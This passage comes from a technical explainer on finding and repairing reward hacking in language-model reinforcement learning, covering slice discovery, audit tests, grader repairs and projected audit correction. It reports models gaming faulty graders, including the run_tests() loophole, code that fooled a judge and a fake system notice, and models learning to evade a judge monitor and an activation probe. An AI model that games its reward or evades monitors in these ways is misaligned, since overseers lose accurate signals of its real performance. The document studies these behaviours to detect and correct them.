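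4. Divide the clusters further to find small groups, and discard divisions that appear spurious.

GEORGE then retrains the model to do better on its worst cluster. The table shows how well the clusters matched known subgroups on which the original model did poorly. Precision is the share of a cluster that belongs to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that the cluster contains.

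| Subgroup | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 8s, made rare | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 63% |
| Water birds photographed on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 42% |
| Land birds photographed on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 55% |
| Benign skin lesions without a coloured patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 76% |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 35% |
| Blond men, with features from another model | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 80% |

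GEORGE found clusters at least this good in 80% of trials for the handwritten digits and in every trial for the others. The last column estimates how useful such a cluster would be for monitoring an exploit. If the noise between prompts is the same everywhere, the rise ÷ noise for an imperfect cluster is:

rise ÷ noise = (value for the exact group) × √(precision × recall)

In the multiple-choice example, the exact group gives 7.3. A cluster as poor as the one for blond men would give 2.6, which is still better than the 1.0 for the whole batch. A discovered group can therefore be useful even if most of its members are unaffected.

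Clusters can also be used to roughly estimate accuracy on the worst subgroup. On the photographs of faces, the original model's overall accuracy was 95.7%, its accuracy on the worst cluster was 56.7%, and its true accuracy on the worst subgroup was 40.3%. But Sohoni and colleagues warn that too many clusters produce spurious groups and make the estimate too pessimistic. Features from another model worked much better for the faces, but GEORGE's usual features worked better on the other datasets.

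Sohoni and colleagues argue that if a model performs differently on two subgroups, its features must separate them to some degree, because its predictions depend only on those features. This argument does not fully carry over to reward hacks. If a model lists every option in all its answers but only some graders accept this, its reward differs between tasks because of the graders, and its features may not separate those tasks.

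*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore variables irrelevant to the task, so their features may omit the variable that defines the group. With training logs, clusters might also just reproduce the environments, because prompts about the same subject have similar features. Engineers could try subtracting each environment's average features before clustering.

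### Finding and describing slices

Machine-learning researchers call a group of examples with a shared attribute a slice, and the search for slices with high error rates slice discovery. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method that also describes the slices in words:

1. Embed: convert each input to a vector, using a model such as CLIP that places images and text in the same space.
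2. Slice: group inputs that have similar vectors and similar errors.
3. Describe: average the vectors in each slice, subtract the average for its most common class, and find the phrase whose vector best matches the result.

The second step fits a statistical model in which an example's contribution to a slice is:

P(slice) × P(vector | slice) × P(true label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ

A higher γ favors finding the same kind of error, and a lower γ favors finding similar inputs. To adapt the method to training logs, engineers could replace the prediction with the training grader's verdict and the true label with the audit grader's. It would then look for similar rollouts that the training grader accepts and the audit grader rejects.

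Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, compared with no more than about 24% for earlier methods. The tests most similar to a faulty grader used slices with many wrong labels. On photographs, Domino ranked the correct name for such a slice first in 39.0% of cases and among its top ten phrases in 48.7%.

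Domino did not always beat a much simpler method that sorts examples by true label and prediction. The simpler method did better when the model had relied on a misleading correlation, as with the chest drains. The equivalent for training logs is a list of rollouts on which the two graders disagree, which is worth reading before trying anything more elaborate. Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that tools like Domino can give false reassurance because they may miss important slices.

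Someone still has to interpret the slices. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people slices from Domino and a similar method called PlaneSpot, along with a baseline of randomly chosen errors. The participants wrote 180 hypotheses about where an object detector did badly, and the researchers tested each one on new images that matched its description. Hypotheses based on slices from Domino or PlaneSpot were more likely to be right than those based on random errors.

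But a hypothesis that matched more of the images in a slice was not significantly more likely to be correct. People also often drew different conclusions from the same slice. For example, an engineer who sees that most rollouts in a cluster contain tables still has to check whether the model cheats more often on other prompts that ask for tables.

### Comparing outputs on the same prompt

Comparing responses within a rollout group removes differences in subject and difficulty. Engineers could use this to look for what the grader rewards:

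1. Find pairs of responses to the same prompt that the training grader scores differently but the audit grader scores the same.
2. List the differences between the responses, such as length, format or particular commands.
3. For each difference, count how often the response with that feature gets the higher training score.
4. Compare the results across answer formats, grader templates and other properties of the prompts.

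OpenAI used this kind of comparison to trace the goblins to a particular reward. The method stops working once every rollout in a group exploits the flaw, so engineers may need to use an earlier checkpoint to get responses that don't exploit it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers satisfying more criteria tended to contain more false claims, but only when they compared answers to the same prompt. When they pooled all prompts and checkpoints, these answers appeared to contain no more false claims than others, or even fewer, because hard prompts produced both low scores and many errors. After they subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation between criteria satisfied and false claims was 0.18. This correlation is weak and does not show that pursuing the criteria caused the errors.

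### Proposing attributes and testing them on fresh data

A language model can compare exploited and honest rollouts and propose attributes that distinguish them, such as "the prompt asks for a single letter". This can uncover properties nobody thought to record, but a proposed attribute may distinguish only the rollouts the model has read.

The risk grows with the number of proposed attributes. Suppose auditors find hacks in 5% of rollouts, spread at random, and a language model proposes 1,000 attributes, each shared by 50 audited rollouts. A typical group contains two or three hacks, but the probability that at least one group contains eight or more (at least 16%) is about 96%. An engineer who looked only at that group would think the attribute explained the hacking. In 50 new rollouts with the same attribute, the chance of eight or more hacks is 0.3%.

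Clustering by errors has the same problem. A method like Domino groups similar errors together, so its clusters can have high error rates in the data used to form them even if the errors are random. Correcting for multiple comparisons requires knowing how many groups were tested, but a clustering algorithm or a language model may implicitly search through far more groups than it reports.

Splitting the data avoids the need to count them. Engineers can search one part, write down a few precise hypotheses, and test only those on the rest. Eyuboglu and colleagues followed this rule by fitting slices on one set of examples and scoring them on another. For training logs, a careful test would take these precautions:

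- Split by prompt, so that rollouts from one prompt never appear in both parts. If many prompts share a template or repository, split by that source instead.
- Fix the definition of the attribute before looking at the test data.
- Label the attribute without seeing the reward or the audit result.
- Compare the hack rate inside the group with the rate outside it, and correct for the number of hypotheses tested.

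The test can use few rollouts if the exploit is common in the group. Suppose the model hacks in half of the group's rollouts and in 1% of others. Ten new rollouts from different prompts in the group have a 95% chance of including at least three hacks. If the group were no different from the rest, the chance would be about 0.01%.

Even an attribute confirmed to correlate with an exploit may not cause it. For example, the exploit might appear on multiple-choice prompts because they all use the same faulty template. Engineers can check by changing one property at a time, such as replacing the template while keeping the question and answer format, and then sampling the model again.

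### Evidence from reinforcement learning logs

The success rates for GEORGE and Domino come from classifiers of images and brain recordings, so they may not apply to rollouts. A closer test is *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which analysed large training runs on the strategy game Diplomacy. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. They grouped related features to form hypotheses about how behaviour changed during training, and also used language models to summarise the logs.

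In an automated evaluation, 90% of the grouped features were statistically significant, and the analysis uncovered a surprising reward hack. But in two user studies, most of the hypotheses written by language models did not help people, and even features that seemed interesting could be worse than useless. Adding information from the analysis to an untrained agent's system prompt improved its score by 14.2%, which suggests that some of the findings described useful behaviour.

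The Diplomacy study looked for changes in behaviour over training, not for a small group of exploited prompts spread across many environments. The CHERRL detection agent did not have to find such a group either, because each bias applied to every prompt. Neither result gives a success rate for finding an exploit like the multiple-choice one.

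## What repairing the exploited tasks achieves

Once engineers have found an exploit, they can usually stop it from earning reward. Removing the learned behavior from the model is harder, and what remains depends on which repair they use.

| Repair | Immediate effect | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the task | The exploit earns nothing there | The learned behaviour, with no further honest practice |
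| Fix the grader | The exploit counts as a failure | The learned behaviour, and any other flaws in the grader |
| Penalise the pattern | The exploit scores below an ordinary failure | Variants that the detector misses |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | The model loses everything it has learned since | The flaw, and the original tendency to exploit it |
| Clean data already generated | Later models do not copy the exploit | The exploit in the current model |

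Dropping an exploited task changes the model least, because no later update penalises the exploit on that task. Only training on other tasks can then weaken it.

Returning to a checkpoint works best if the checkpoint is from well before the visible rise. Lyu and colleagues found that an exploit is rewarded hundreds of times before it takes hold, so a checkpoint from just before that point would already contain part of the exploit.

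Cleaning data matters when another model will learn from it. GPT-5.5, for example, kept the goblin habit after OpenAI had found its source. Deleting the bad examples is safer than diluting them with good ones. *Countdown-Code* found that the proportion of cheating examples mattered, but contrasts this with the result of Souly and colleagues, who found that a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough regardless of dataset size.

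### Fixing the grader during a run

A repaired grader discourages an exploit only when another rollout in the same group succeeds. For illustration, suppose the model uses the exploit in half of its rollouts on a prompt and solves the task honestly in half of the others. After the repair, 90% of groups of eight contain an honest success and so push the model away from the exploit. If the model already uses the exploit 99% of the time, only 4% of groups contain an honest success. In the other groups, every rollout fails and the group adds nothing to the update.

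Scoring the exploit below an ordinary failure would help only slightly, because 92% of groups would contain only exploits, all with the same score. A late repair may therefore also require returning to an earlier checkpoint.

Some grader repairs stop the hacking. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, describes reinforcement learning runs that used its grader as the reward. In search tasks, where a successful agent needed only one write action, the agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex code, which the judge wrongly accepted. Adding a general style check prevented further hacking in follow-up runs.

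### Rejecting one pattern by rule

Whether a repair lasts depends partly on which other exploits are available. To simulate a patch, Lyu and colleagues reran four of their hard-problem runs with a rule that always rejected one planted pattern. Each rerun began from the original starting model, so it resembled returning to an early checkpoint with a partly repaired grader. An exploit took hold in all four reruns.

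In two runs, they rejected the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the same exploit took hold first as in the original runs. In the other two, they rejected the pattern that had originally taken hold first, and a different one replaced it. The first exploit in these runs appeared only 10 and 20 steps later than in the originals.

Exposure, the product of propensity and false-positive rate, correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs. The false-positive rate alone predicted none. The three exploits took hold at steps 60, 80 and 50, against predicted steps of 55, 61 and 66. In the fourth run, exposure predicted a fake system notice that the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of the starting model's responses, so the notice had almost no advantage and did not spread.

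These runs probably overstate how readily a replacement appears, because Lyu and colleagues had planted 14 patterns in the model. They still show why engineers shouldn't simply repair the flaw with the highest false-positive rate, since the model may rarely use it.

### Penalising what a monitor detects

If engineers cannot repair the grader, they can add a monitor that lowers the reward when it detects an exploit. Wong and colleagues tested a language-model judge and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) on the run_tests() loophole, but most runs still ended in reward hacking.

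The model learned to evade both monitors. In runs with the judge, 29% of hacks included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. The share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Hacks with these features were slightly more likely to fool the judge. In runs with the probe, the model first used hacks that the probe already missed, then changed its activations so that the probe gave hacks lower scores.

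A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random, which left no pattern for the model to exploit. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy.

A probe trained on the actual exploit, using outputs from three earlier runs, worked much better. It prevented hacking when Wong and colleagues repeated those three runs. It also suppressed hacking in runs with new data orders, but the model's activations in those runs still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores. Engineers therefore cannot rely on the probe that supplies the penalty to confirm that the exploit is gone.

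### When reward rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses training with a grader that stays faulty. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, automated checks supply the reward. The paper assumes that the grader accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and that training follows the exact gradient of mean reward in continuous time.

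Let p be the pass rate and h the hacked share, the proportion of accepted responses that are wrong. The proportion of all responses that are correct is p × (1 − h). It falls when:

p × (rate of change of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the loss of correct responses as hacks replace them among accepted responses, and the right side is the gain from a higher pass rate. If the pass rate rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted responses that are hacks rises from 30% to 45%, correct responses fall from 42% to 38.5% of all responses, even though reward has increased.

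Moya and colleagues show that the hacked share grows when the sum of two terms, hack bias and leakage, is positive. Hack bias, which is never negative, arises because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. Leakage is positive when learning to favour correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones, and negative when that learning works against hacks.

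They tested this in a simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each. The pass rate started at 67%.

| Initial hacked share | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correctness as reward rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | Fell throughout |

In this example, hacks start to gain on correct responses when their initial share exceeds 25%, which is a reason to repair the tasks early. This threshold does not apply generally, because at an initial hacked share of 30%, correctness could fall early or not at all depending only on the features of the rejected responses.

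### What reward feedback cannot reveal

Reward feedback shows how the pass rate changes, but not how accepted responses divide into correct ones and hacks. Even a record of every prompt, response, score and gradient would be the same whether all accepted responses were correct or some were hacks, because the grader gives the same scores in both cases. Moya and colleagues prove three limits on methods that use only this record:

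- Detection: a monitor raises an alarm equally often whether or not hacks exist.
- Identification: even if engineers know that hacks exist, no monitor can guarantee the right label for any accepted response.
- Control: no adjustment to training can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct responses.

The third limit is that the record doesn't show which responses are hacks and which are correct. If the two were swapped, the record would stay the same, but an adjustment that had helped would now do harm.

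The proofs rule out guarantees that hold for every possible division into right and wrong, but a monitor that uses knowledge of the task is still possible. For example, an engineer knows that a lone brace doesn't solve a mathematics problem, and that knowledge comes from outside the record.

A KL penalty keeps the hack rate within √(KL ÷ 2) of its value in the reference model, but does not determine whether the rate rises or falls. With a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, a hack rate of 5% could still rise to 15%.

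### Projected audit correction

Audits can supply the information by labelling accepted responses as correct or wrong. Projected audit correction uses these labels as follows:

1. Audit some accepted responses, and use the hacks among them to estimate the change in weights that makes hacks more likely.
2. Estimate the change in weights that raises mean reward.
3. Remove the part of the hack direction that lies along the reward direction.
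4. Add a step against the remaining hack direction to the ordinary update.

The third step, the projection, leaves the immediate growth of the pass rate unchanged, so if the correction lowers the hack rate, it raises the rate of correct responses by the same amount.

Suppose a model has two weights, the reward direction is (3, 0) and the hack direction is (1, 1). The direction for correct responses is the reward direction minus the hack direction, or (2, −1). A small step against the whole hack direction lowers hacks by 2 units and correct responses by 1. The projection removes the part of the hack direction that lies along the reward direction, which leaves (0, 1). A small step against (0, 1) lowers hacks by 1 unit and raises correct responses by 1.

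The theorem about this method keeps the earlier assumptions and adds others:

- The probabilities of correct responses and hacks change smoothly with the weights, and both stay above zero.
- The audits cover every hack the model produces.
- The correction is strong enough to outweigh the growth in hacks caused by the faulty reward.

If the correction outweighs hack bias and leakage, the hacked share falls and correct responses become more common. If it also outweighs the full effect of the reward update on hacks, the hack rate falls too. If the correction stays strong relative to the hacked share throughout a period of training, the theorem bounds the hacked share by an initial part that decays exponentially plus a remainder that depends on how strongly the faulty reward continues to push the model toward hacks.

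Auditing only some hacks can work if their direction is similar enough to that of the unaudited ones. With random audits, weighting each hack found by the inverse of its chance of selection gives the right direction on average, but the result can be noisy. For example, a hack with a 25% chance of selection counts four times.

The noise is a particular problem for narrow exploits. If 41 of 8,192 rollouts exploit one environment, auditing 1% of accepted responses would catch at least one of those hacks in only about a third of steps. Engineers who have located the environment can audit it more heavily if they weight the results correctly. Moya and colleagues also caution that the theorem concerns averages over all prompts, so correctness could still fall on some of them.

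### Results with a language model

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. Each prompt gave rules for replacing six digits with pairs of digits to produce a 12-digit answer, but the grader checked only the last two digits. A hint in the prompt had the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the model could hack the grader by copying it.

Training began with fine-tuning on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected responses, followed by 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with 16 responses per round. The table shows results on test prompts, averaged over five runs of each method. The unprojected correction moves against the whole hack direction.

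| Method | Accepted responses audited | Pass rate | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Unprojected correction | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Unprojected correction | 50% | 99.1% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| Projected correction | 50% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
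| Unprojected correction | 25% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Every method ended with a pass rate of about 99%, so you could not tell from mean reward whether a model solved 2% of the problems or 97%. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took about 72 labels per run instead of 293 and preserved most of the benefit.

After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it, but the projection did not improve the final results.

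This is good evidence that correctness labels can reverse the growth of a common exploit, but the test conditions were favourable. The exploit worked on every prompt, the labels were exact, and the model could already solve 30% of the problems. If the model has stopped trying honest solutions, the correction may fail for the same reason as a late grader repair. When all eight responses to a prompt are audited hacks, that prompt contributes nothing to the estimated hack direction. The comparison also omits using the correctness labels as the reward, a simpler option when every response is audited.

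### Checking a repair

To check a repair, engineers should score new rollouts from the affected stratum with both the training grader and an audit grader. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robot-control models, recommends a panel of graders that the model has never trained against. If the repair used audit labels or a monitor, the check needs a different audit grader, because the model may have learned to satisfy the original one.

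Engineers should measure the exploit rate and the honest success rate separately, because a model can stop cheating without learning to do the task. They can sample the affected group of tasks before the repair, just after it and again later.

They should also recalculate the exposure of the remaining exploits, using the repaired grader and the current model. In Lyu and colleagues' runs with planted patterns and hard problems, an exploit took hold in 12 of the 13 where the highest exposure was at least 1.92 expected rewards per step, and in none of the 8 where it was lower. That threshold would not carry over to a different training set-up, but a high remaining exposure is still a warning.

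When the repaired grader begins to reject an exploit that the model uses constantly, the pass rate drops sharply. A pattern that the grader accepts 30% of the time might have been below the average pass rate before the repair and could now be far above it.

A repair can remove the exploit from the tasks where engineers found it while the model continues to use it elsewhere. Engineers should therefore search for the exploit on tasks outside the stratum, including under other system prompts, and compare honest performance on those tasks with that of a checkpoint from before the repair. They should repeat these checks as training continues. *No Free Checker* explains that training moves a model towards responses that its grader misjudges, so a single correction stops working after the next round.
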